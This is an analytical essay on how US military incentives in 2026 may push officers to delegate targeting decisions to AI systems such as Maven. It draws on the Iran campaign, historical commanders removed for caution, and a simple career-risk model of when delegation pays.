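The US military now rewards programs and offices for adopting AI quickly. Its main policy documents do not reward officers for letting AI decide what to attack, and no officer is publicly known to have been promoted, rated higher or lower, or removed from a post over the use of AI. A staff can use AI heavily, for example to draft supply requests, without delegating any decisions about force to it. But some of the new measures of speed could push officers toward delegating such decisions, even if nobody designed them to.

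### The January memorandum

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". The effort centers on seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single accountable leader. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to AI models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

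| What the Pentagon measures | Who has to respond | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of deployment and "operational cycle-time" | Leaders of the seven projects | Monthly reports to the deputy secretary |
| Speed and impact of other AI projects | Every service, combatant command and agency, with at least three projects each | A ranking, with monthly progress reports |
| How much people use an AI system, and its effect on missions | The teams building the systems | Main basis for future funding |
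| Whether new models are in use within 30 days of public release | AI suppliers | A primary criterion for buying models |
| Whether exercises make meaningful use of AI | Organizations that run the exercises | A funding review if they do not |

Hegseth also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, including testing requirements. An official who refuses to share data with the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

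A monthly ranking by speed creates a record of delay, which peacetime usually lacks, and under the seven-day rule, a person who refuses must explain the decision. The memorandum therefore penalizes delay in peacetime somewhat as war does. Hegseth made this explicit when he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its makers and users intend, but Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk. His sentence is about fielding AI in general, so it would apply to a program that schedules truck repairs as well as to one that ranks targets, where a mistake would do far more harm.

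Rewarding AI use may not produce much useful work. If Colonel Pettit's superiors ranked brigades by how often they used AI, she could raise her brigade's rank by having her staff summarize every email with it. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI despite that increase, and that the quality of the results was still uncertain. The requirement to measure effects on missions is meant to address this, but those effects are much harder to measure than how often people use AI.

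Operational cycle time is the measure most likely to encourage delegation. The term could mean how quickly programmers update the software or how quickly a unit acts. Suppose that Pettit's staff needs 40 minutes to prepare each strike and 20 for an officer to check it. If AI cuts the preparation to two minutes, the check takes 20 of the remaining 22 minutes, and she can shorten the cycle much further only by speeding up the check.

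### The June memorandum

Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced Joe Biden's policy on AI in national security, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. In it, Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". He also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", called for rigorous testing, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

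Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that Trump asked for both speed and assurance without naming an office to provide the assurance or directing money to it. The claim that he named no office is a little too strong, because he told the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods. But he gave them 120 days, while the January strategy allows 30 days for fielding a new model. A model released on the day he signed could have been in use for three months before the testing methods were due.

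Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers, but they worry that hasty evaluation will defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model when nobody has established how it fails. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and has not commented on the projects' status. No consequences for the accountable leaders have been publicly reported.

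Trump's memorandum makes commanders accountable "at every level of command" for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The passage does not specify who is responsible for a mistaken strike that AI recommended. Ordinary military law still applies to the commander, so an officer who approves such a strike cannot count on the policy for protection.

### What officers have been told about risk

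Hegseth addressed hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2025. He attacked a "zero-defect command culture" in which officers "execute not to lose instead of to win" (transcript in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Hegseth's Speech to Generals and Admirals*). He called the desire for a blemish-free record "the worst of all incentives", which is close to the theory that peacetime careers reward caution. As a remedy, he announced that the services would change how long adverse information stays in personnel records, so that minor or honest mistakes would not count against officers throughout their careers.

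If the services carry this out, it should make officers somewhat bolder. In the earlier peacetime example, an officer gained 1 point for a success and lost 10 for a visible failure, so trying made sense only if the chance of success was above 91 percent. Reducing the loss to 5 points lowers that threshold to 83 percent, and reducing it to 2 lowers it to 67 percent. The officer would still pass up many good opportunities, because a success would still earn only 1 point.

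Hegseth said little about AI in the speech except that he wanted more of it "in everything". Most of the changes he tied to risk aversion concerned complaints against commanders, and he wanted to make it easier to enforce rules on fitness and grooming. Under his policy, a failed experiment with AI would probably count as an honest mistake, but an officer responsible for a strike on a hospital would find out only afterwards whether that did too.

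Hegseth named George Marshall and Henry Stimson as his model and claimed that the same reforms, made before the Second World War, had won it. But Marshall removed officers before the war mostly because of their age. Hegseth explained his own removals by saying that it was nearly impossible to change a culture with the people who had helped create it, and that when in doubt he followed his gut. Frank Kendall, who was secretary of the Air Force under Biden and is hardly neutral, thinks the result has been a climate of fear (Bennett and Sagalyn, *Hegseth has created climate of fear at Pentagon*). Still, an officer who cannot tell what will lead to dismissal has little reason to trust a promise about honest mistakes.

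Some pressure to adopt AI reaches individual leaders. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink writes that he expects every leader to champion AI and that carrying out the strategy is "not optional". An officer could reasonably expect a superior who reads this to notice stalling, although the statement is much weaker than a rule for promotion boards.

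The Army has begun to reward technical skill. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* announced a specialty for AI officers, with the first volunteers applying in January 2026. But an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point had warned that the AI Scholars program, which has trained officers in machine learning since 2019, fitted so poorly with the Army's promotion boards that it risked becoming known as a "career killer". An army that has trouble promoting its AI experts is unlikely to be promoting infantry officers for relying on AI.

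The clearest penalty for caution about AI fell on a company, Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was using on classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous killing, but Hegseth's January strategy called for contracts that allow "any lawful use". When the two sides could not agree, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Kendall, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, sympathized with the government's refusal to accept such terms but called the designation an abuse of power. The Pentagon was demanding the freedom to delegate decisions to AI, not requiring officers to do so, but an officer with similar doubts would probably have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

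### AI in the Iran campaign

The war that began on 28 February 2026 was the first large American campaign in which AI helped with targeting throughout. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to find suspected militants in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. With Claude built in, it could list possible targets by type and rank them by importance. It then suggested which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon. After a strike, it could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, citing the Guardian, that the system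 used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike was legal.

The campaign's most famous figure is the roughly 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that the military used Claude to "generate and prioritize" about that many. But The Decoder's summary of the same Washington Post reporting says that the system suggested hundreds of targets and that 1,000 was the number struck. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the campaign followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets. Kendall likewise said that most of the early targets were fixed sites the military already knew about.

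The pace of the strikes also suggests that those on the first day depended on a prepared list of targets. The table combines Caine's figure with later official counts from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The official counts are minimums, so the averages are approximate.

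| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second 24 hours | about 250 | 250 |
| 2 to 11 March | about 4,250 | 470 |
| 11 March to 6 April | about 7,500 | 290 |

If AI had been finding most of the targets from the beginning, the number might not have dropped by three-quarters on the second day, although aircraft and ships also needed time to rearm. The recovery in the following week fits the claim that Maven helped staffs find new targets quickly, but it also fits the simpler explanation that weakened Iranian defenses let American aircraft fly more attacks.

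Staffs used Maven heavily. According to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, classified use rose 89 percent in a month, and at its peak the system processed about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is about as much as 80,000 heavy civilian users would process, assuming each uses perhaps 250,000 tokens a day. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the work produced. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said that Maven had been used for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, but this could mean anything from finding a target to planning the route to it.

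The war strengthened Maven's position. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the deputy defense secretary gave it stable funding as a formal program, in a memo seen by Bloomberg in March. By September every combatant command was using Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported that it was spreading to logistics and budgeting. An officer on one of those staffs can hardly avoid using AI, so its use is no longer much evidence of whether that officer is bold or cautious.

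### Who approved the strikes

Brad Cooper, the admiral who ran the campaign, said on 11 March that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". He said again in April that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also describes a person choosing the aircraft or other weapon and then ordering the strike. There is no good evidence that Maven launched attacks by itself.

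It is much less clear how carefully people considered each strike. The campaign averaged 342 targets a day. Twenty officers each reviewing one target at a time for ten hours a day would have had 35 minutes per target, while two officers would have had three and a half minutes. Public accounts do not give the number of reviewers or how often they rejected a recommendation. Some targets also needed little new review because planners had studied them for years. Without knowing how long the reviews took, nobody can tell from assurances about a human in the loop whether officers were really delegating decisions to AI.

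Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become normal, militaries may trade human consideration for speed. Stanley replies that people and machines both make mistakes, and that they work best as a team when each checks the other. He is right in principle, but the human check only helps if the person has time to disagree and some information the machine lacks.

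Cooper himself later stressed the consequences of errors in a late May memo to his forces on protecting civilians. By then the public knew about the strike on the school in Minab. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) quotes the memo as denying that the law of armed conflict is "a constraint on our lethality". A message like this from the admiral probably matters more to an officer in his command than a Pentagon ranking of software projects.

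In an interview with Task & Purpose, David Deptula, the retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. He thinks the standard should be whether commanders keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. By the official account, Maven supported the kill chain in Iran rather than controlling it. But the same system can do either, depending on how tired or hurried its users are.

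### Kendall's case for letting AI decide

Kendall goes further than the official policy. At a discussion on 16 July 2026, reported in Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he said that once people are confident that AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", they should let it decide. He wants the military to verify first that a system does exactly what its designers intended, and to train operators in many simulations that also show whether their interventions were necessary. The machine should start out better than a human at his best, since it will never be tired or afraid.

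Kendall's best evidence is his flight in an F-16 controlled by AI. The aircraft practiced combat maneuvers against an experienced pilot, and neither plane was allowed below 10,000 feet. When Kendall's plane reached that limit, the AI pulled it up and immediately resumed the maneuver. He judged the AI to be as good as the Air Force's best pilots at this task. He also thinks AI could become perfect at a rifle-range exercise in which soldiers decide whether to shoot at pop-up targets.

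If his condition holds, the argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose that officers wrongly approve 4 strikes in 100 and an AI system wrongly approves 2. Over 13,000 targets, leaving the decisions to officers would result in 260 more mistaken strikes. A commander who kept the decision only to feel responsible would be accepting all of those additional mistakes for that reason alone.

It is hard to know when the condition holds. An altimeter shows immediately whether an aircraft is too low, and testers on a rifle range know the correct answer for every target, but even after an attack it may be unclear whether a building still housed a headquarters. Testers need roughly 1,100 cases each for the person and the machine to distinguish a 2 percent error rate from a 4 percent one with reasonable confidence, and somebody has to know the correct answer to every case. The cases must also resemble those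 in the next war. A 30-day schedule for new models leaves little time for this testing, so the Pentagon's speed targets make Kendall's standard harder to meet.

Better decisions would be worth having even against a slow enemy, so Kendall's argument does not depend on fear of being outpaced. But he also believes that the United States is racing China toward automated weapons, which the Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more* describes as the warning of his new book, *Lethal Autonomy*. The two arguments can conflict, because someone who fears losing the race has a reason to accept less proof that the machine makes better decisions.

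### China and Ukraine

Kendall told ChinaTalk that the two countries were close, and that he was afraid China would be more open-minded and commit to larger changes sooner. An American official's worry about a rival is little evidence of what Chinese officers gain or lose by using AI. China's armed forces officially aim for "intelligentized" warfare, and their newspapers have complained for about a decade about officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who distrust their officers may welcome advice from AI. But the Communist Party wants firm control over its army, which gives it reason to dislike weapons that act by themselves. Officially, it has removed generals in recent years mostly for corruption and disloyalty.

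Ukraine rewards results more directly. Kendall described a frequently updated dashboard on which its drone brigades compete over how many Russian soldiers they have killed. German fighter pilots in the Second World War took more risks when a former comrade was honored, and a scoreboard could have a similar effect on drone crews, who mostly risk other people's lives. The dashboard ranks brigades by kills rather than by their use of AI, so a brigade that used software to pick targets would move up only if the software produced more kills. The American measures reward a unit for using AI even if the AI only writes reports.

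## Would faster decisions have saved the commanders removed for caution?

Faster decisions probably wouldn't have saved most of these commanders. McClellan, Lucas and Dowdy don't seem to have needed much time to decide. Mostly they chose to wait or to go carefully, and a computer would only have helped them make that choice sooner. A much faster system might have helped only one of the four, Captain Brindel of the *Stark*, who lost his command for unreadiness rather than caution. His ship already had such a system, but the crew had left it on standby.

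The idea that slow deciders lose owes a lot to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, notes that doctrine often ties success to completing this cycle faster and more accurately than the enemy. But a general can take three weeks to complete one cycle for reasons that have little to do with deciding.

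### Five kinds of delay

Suppose that Colonel Pettit crosses her river 48 hours later than her superior wanted. The time might divide up like this:

- *Gathering information.* Her scouts need 10 hours to look at the far bank.
- *Estimating the enemy.* Her staff mistake a company for a battalion, so she waits 14 hours for more guns.
- *Willingness to accept losses.* She expects to lose 40 soldiers by day and 10 by night, so she waits 8 hours for darkness.
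- *Preparing and moving forces.* The boats take 15 hours to arrive.
- *Decision time.* She and her staff spend one hour comparing options and writing the order.

Software that did the last step instantly would get her across after 47 hours, a saving of 2 percent. Real delays can't be split into steps this neatly, because a bad estimate or a fear of losses can lead a commander to wait, and the decision to wait can take only a second.

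The table applies the split to the four commanders. The ratings are judgments, and the categories overlap.

| | McClellan, 1862 | Lucas, 1944 | Dowdy, 2003 | Brindel, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | Weeks | Eight days | Hours to days | About four minutes |
| Gathering information | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Large |
| Estimating the enemy | Large | Moderate | Moderate | Large |
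| Willingness to accept losses | Large | Large | Large | Small |
| Preparing and moving forces | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| Decision time | Small | Small | Small | Moderate |
| Main part | Willingness to accept losses | Preparing forces | Moving forces | Estimating the enemy |
| Could fast AI have shortened it? | Hardly | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes, if the crew had used it |

### Three commanders who had already decided

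McClellan could decide quickly, as he apparently did when Lee's lost orders reached him. His long wait after Antietam was a choice. He did not want to move his army yet, and software that wrote his marching orders instantly would not have changed that.

Before he landed, Lucas had more or less decided to build up his beachhead first, and shipping limited how fast he could do it. Better information would have given him reason to advance early, while the Germans were still disorganized, and later reason not to make the attack he finally launched on 30 January.

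AI could have helped Dowdy a little more. At Nasiriyah he was unsure of his fuel and, according to *WSJ on the case of Colonel Dowdy*, did not know what resistance he would meet on the detour. Software could have worked out the fuel in seconds, and drones might have scouted the road. There was much less time to save at Kut. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *With the 1st Marine Division in Iraq, 2003*, the regiment retraced its steps and went around by other highways, covering 200 kilometers in 24 hours. It gained time by accepting more danger. The Los Angeles Times reported that after Mattis pressed his officers for speed, the Marines drove all night with their headlights on, normally a breach of security.

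Some of the delay was not Dowdy's doing. In Inside the Pentagon's article *Marine General*, Mattis said his toughest order of the campaign was to call back his assault units when his superiors imposed a pause. After Dowdy's removal, the division still had to stop at the Diyala River, just short of Baghdad. Briefers had called the river a minor obstacle, but on 6 April the Marines reported searching 60 kilometers of it without finding a usable crossing, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Basrah, Baghdad and Beyond*. By the time all the regiments were across, on 8 April, the division had one day's supply of food.

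The same history also has some opposing evidence. Events moved faster than staffs could write orders, and special operations units needed up to 96 hours to plan. Officers coped by acting on preliminary orders and on what they knew their commander wanted. David McKiernan, who commanded the allied ground forces, thought it better not to act on first reports because they were so often wrong, so a system that reacted to them within seconds would have acted on many errors.

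Planning software now in development shows that caution has little to do with slow calculation. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a West Point project in which an AI learns to lead a simulated squad of about ten soldiers against a similar enemy squad. The AI earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and it loses 0.5 for each of its own soldiers killed. If it kills all ten enemies and loses nine soldiers, it scores 5 points (5 + 4.5 − 4.5). If it never attacks, it scores about zero. If the penalty for each of its own dead rises to 2 points, the same victory scores −8.5 and staying put becomes the better choice, even though the computer is just as fast. Dowdy and Mattis disagreed about something like the size of that penalty.

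### Four minutes on the *Stark*

Even on the *Stark*, the crew had time to act. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. The watch officer expected the jet to fly past. The U.S. Navy's investigation (2018) found that the jet turned toward the ship at about 9:05 p.m. and that nobody noticed for about two minutes. By then the pilot was firing his first missile.

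The crew spent much of the remaining two minutes getting ready. An ensign could not start the weapons console until he had asked the ship's second-in-command to get up from it. The technician who operated the Phalanx gun had gone to the toilet almost twenty minutes earlier and was still away. Another sailor took about 45 seconds to arm the chaff launchers. According to the Pentagon's account in the Los Angeles Times (1987), the ship's fire-control radar locked on to the jet about five seconds before the first missile hit.

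Software that noticed the turn at once would have given the crew about four minutes instead of two, by far the largest gain that speed offers in any of the four cases. But the sailor watching for missile radars had switched off the audible alarm because it went off too often. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel said that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because on automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He also said, in an interview quoted by Time, that superiors had drilled into every captain in the Gulf how an American warship nearly shot down an Iranian 747 carrying pilgrims. The crew would have distrusted a newer system too. A system trained on those 330 missions might also have predicted that the jet would fly past.

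The alert crew of the destroyer *Coontz* got its defenses ready in time at ordinary human speed. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi jet of the same type came within 39 miles of the ship. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned toward the *Coontz*, so nobody knows whether these defenses would have worked.

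### Where seconds matter

Decision time is the main limit in defending against missiles, rockets and shells already in the air. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives typical response times. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armored vehicles, destroy incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Systems that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds fire within seconds of detecting them. Aegis warships and Patriot batteries also respond in seconds, although a person can still intervene.

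Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes giving a person at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack itself. The proposal relies mainly on studies of drivers taking over from self-driving cars, who needed at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the road. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defenses would be exempt. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 meters arrives in about half a second, so a five-second wait would make a tank's defenses useless.

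In a larger campaign, the same five-second wait would add very little time. For the roughly 13,000 targets struck in Iran, it would total about 18 hours over 38 days, or less than half an hour a day. Five seconds is also far too short to find out whether a building has become a school.

The Patriot shows why commanders need automation in air defense and how it goes wrong. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode, because the software handled ambiguous aircraft badly. But in 1991, Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step of an engagement, and the Army came to rely on automatic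 mode.

In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they left the system on automatic but put the launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system fired at once, and the interceptor hit the F-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

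The Air Force then took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. The Army needed the speed, but speed alone was not enough, because the Army had not trained its crews well enough to supervise a system that fast.

### What AI could still change

Defenders of military AI can reply that it helps with much more than the final decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that decision-support systems help mainly with observing and orienting, by turning raw intelligence into a coherent picture. McClellan needed that kind of help. Before Antietam he believed he was outnumbered, but if Stephen Sears's figures are right, he had roughly a two-to-one advantage. An accurate count from drone images might well have changed his mind, and this is the best reason to think that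 AI could have saved his command.

But he needed accuracy much more than speed. A correct count that took three days would have served him almost as well as one that took three seconds. He would also have had to believe the count, and according to Sears he had inflated some of the estimates himself.

AI planning could save time in preparation too. A general's order starts a new round of planning at each level below, so part of what a general calls preparation is decision time for colonels and captains. If five levels of command each took six hours to plan and software cut that to one hour each, the army would move 25 hours sooner. That would have been worth more to Dowdy's division than the night drive around Kut, but it would have been only about 2 percent of the seven weeks between Antietam and McClellan's removal.

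The technology for this is still in its early stages at the lowest levels of command. Corbett wants results within six hours from a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, but his simulation so far has no vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and its squad cannot send anyone ahead to scout. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design for larger operations, and the Pentagon's Thunderforge project aims to bring AI agents into planning at senior headquarters.

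A more serious possibility is that the enemy also uses AI. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that if one side lets machines decide without human approval, human review becomes the other side's slowest step, however good that side's software is. Its best evidence comes from cyberattacks. According to the industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who needs two days to approve a fix will often be too late.

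Large numbers of weapons could bring the same problem to higher levels of command. In Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, Air Force general David Kumashiro asks how people could follow thousands of kill chains at once. If 1,000 drones and missiles arrive within ten minutes and each needs ten seconds of attention, seventeen officers would have to work without pause. A commander with only three officers would have to let machines handle most of the attack or let most of it through.

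How far up the chain of command this applies depends on what the enemy can do with the time it gains. An enemy general who decides two hours sooner, but whose troops move at the pace of Dowdy's regiment, gains about 17 kilometers. That is useful, but a good defensive position or a destroyed bridge could easily cancel it. If the general's missiles and drones are already in range, however, they can hit the other side's airfields before its aircraft take off.

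## When would fear of being outpaced lead a commander to delegate to AI?

A commander who fears being outpaced would delegate to AI when doing so lowers the risk of being removed for slowness by more than it raises the risk of being removed for a mistake. This depends heavily on how superiors treat mistakes involving AI. A commander might delegate even when the real gain in speed is small. Faster software would hardly have moved McClellan's army sooner, but a general in his position might still hand decisions to it to show an impatient president that something was happening.

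### A model of the choice

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. During a campaign, Colonel Pettit can either keep decisions about attacks for herself and her staff (H, for human) or delegate them to an AI system (D). Her career depends on three chances:

- $s$ is the chance that her superior removes her for being slow.
- $e$ is the chance of a serious error, such as a strike on a hospital.
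- $b$ is the chance that her superior removes her if a serious error happens.

Her total risk of removal is roughly $s + e \times b$. Adding the two parts slightly overstates it, because nobody can lose the same command twice, but the difference is minor when the risks are small. Delegating is therefore safer for her career when

$$s_H - s_D > e_D b_D - e_H b_H$$

The left side is the protection she gains against being accused of acting too slowly, and the right side is the added risk of losing her command over an error.

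| Keep / delegate | Peacetime | War | War, with AI errors punished more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal for slowness (*s*) | 1% / 0% | 12% / 4% | 12% / 4% |
| Serious error (*e*) | 2% / 4% | 10% / 20% | 10% / 20% |
| Removal after an error (*b*) | 80% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 60% |
| Total risk of removal | 2.6% / 3.2% | 15% / 10% | 15% / 16% |
| Safer for her career | Keep | Delegate | Keep |

In peacetime, delegating lowers Pettit's risk of being removed for slowness by 1 percentage point but raises her risk of being removed for errors by 1.6 points, so she keeps the decisions.

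In war, slowness threatens her career much more, and her superior forgives more errors because many attacks go wrong and commanders still have to launch them. Delegating now lowers the risk to her career from slowness by 8 points and raises the risk from errors by 3. It is safer for her even though it doubles the number of serious errors, and it would remain safer until it made them almost four times as common.

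Suppose a commander's superior is twice as likely to remove her for an error when she has delegated. If she delegates, her risk of being removed for being outpaced still falls by 8 percentage points, but her risk of being removed for an error rises by 9, so she keeps making the decisions herself. The two choices are equally safe for her when the chance of removal after an AI error is 55 percent.

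In real wars, superiors differ in how much they forgive. Lincoln removed Pope and Burnside after failed offensives. If wartime superiors removed commanders after 80 percent of serious errors, as in the peacetime example, both choices would carry a 20 percent risk of removal, and the fear of looking slow would no longer be enough to favor delegating.

The formula measures only what is good for Pettit. A faster brigade might win sooner and save lives, which could outweigh the extra errors, or it might gain two hours that nobody can use. Her career risk would be the same in both cases if her superior could not tell them apart.

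### Would delegating cause more errors?

If the AI system made fewer serious errors than Pettit's staff, and her superior treated both kinds of error alike, delegating would reduce both of her risks, so she could prefer it even without fear.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks that AI could often be more reliable than a soldier. In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, he imagines soldiers who have heard that a threat is linked to a white van. When one appears, they must judge it by how it moves, the time of day and how near it is to known dangers. He argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can learn them too. If the situation is too new for a model trained on a lot of data, he adds, a tired soldier with seconds to decide will probably do no better.

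Human judgment is not always safer, but a soldier in a strange situation may at least notice that it is strange and hold fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong answers in another, with nothing to alert the people using it. An enemy can also feed it misleading data. Both problems are probably worst in the first weeks of a war, when commanders know least about the enemy and may be most afraid of falling behind.

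Using AI can also usefully slow a decision. After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An officer who uses AI to check whether a target's record is out of date accepts a little more delay in return for fewer errors, which is the opposite of the trade-off in the model.

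### Fear of falling behind

Pettit doesn't know her chance of removal for slowness, so she has to guess it from rumors, a few famous cases and her superior's tone on the radio. Suppose that in the second case her true chance is 6 percent if she keeps her decisions and still 4 percent if she delegates. Delegating would gain her 2 points and lose her 3, so she should keep the decisions. But if she believes the 6 percent figure is 12 percent, she will delegate.

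A mistaken belief that superiors punish slowness can partly come true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If many commanders delegate because they hold this belief, the ones who don't will start to look slow, as Joe Dowdy did beside the Army division on the other road to Baghdad. In the third case of the model, delegating becomes the safer choice once the risk of removal for slowness passes 13 percent. That is only one percentage point above its starting value, so a few faster colleagues might be enough to raise it that far.

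Fear of the enemy can also lead a commander to delegate to AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that worry about an adversary's use of AI may do more to speed up delegation of high-level decisions than improvements in the technology do. Lukas Filler writes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that China's plans to make decisions faster than humans can react have sharpened American fears that hesitation itself is a liability.

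The pressure to delegate should be strongest on whoever is already losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that automated decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and mentions the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. It concedes that AI might make such decisions more rationally. A commander whose superior has lost patience is in a similar position. If Pettit's risk of removal for slowness were 30 percent and delegating still reduced it to 4, her total risk of losing her command would be 24 percent if she delegated and 33 percent if she didn't, even if every serious AI error led to her removal. Kedziora and Stone's distrusted general, who attacks because waiting will certainly end his career, makes a similar calculation.

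### Why careers might favor delegation

Superiors can see delay more easily than bad judgment. A map shows that Pettit's brigade has not moved since Tuesday, but it is much harder to tell whether her plan was sensible, and the result of the battle may not settle it. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the Army War College's press, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation in the data. A superior with little time will probably judge her by the delay.

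Michael Hay, a research psychologist with the US Army, makes the career argument most directly in *When AI is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* (2026). A commander who follows his own judgment and is wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who follows an AI recommendation can say that he used "the most advanced tool available". In the model, this makes $b_D$ lower than $b_H$.

If such an excuse halved the chance of removal after an AI error in the wartime example, from 30 to 15 percent, the AI could make twice as many errors without adding to the risk to Pettit's career. The excuse could even change the peacetime result. Keeping her decisions in peacetime carries a total risk of 2.6 percent, so delegating becomes safer for her once the chance of removal after an AI error falls below 65 percent. A cautious peacetime officer might then delegate mainly to avoid blame rather than for speed.

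It may also be unclear whom to blame for a system's errors. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how authority spreads among designers, commanders and operators as systems become more autonomous. They also expect users under time pressure to skip the ongoing checks that would reveal errors. If so, superiors would discover fewer errors.

A commander who refuses to delegate may also need many more people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that about twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pettit could still have her twenty people examine each target properly, but they would process far fewer targets than the neighboring brigade.

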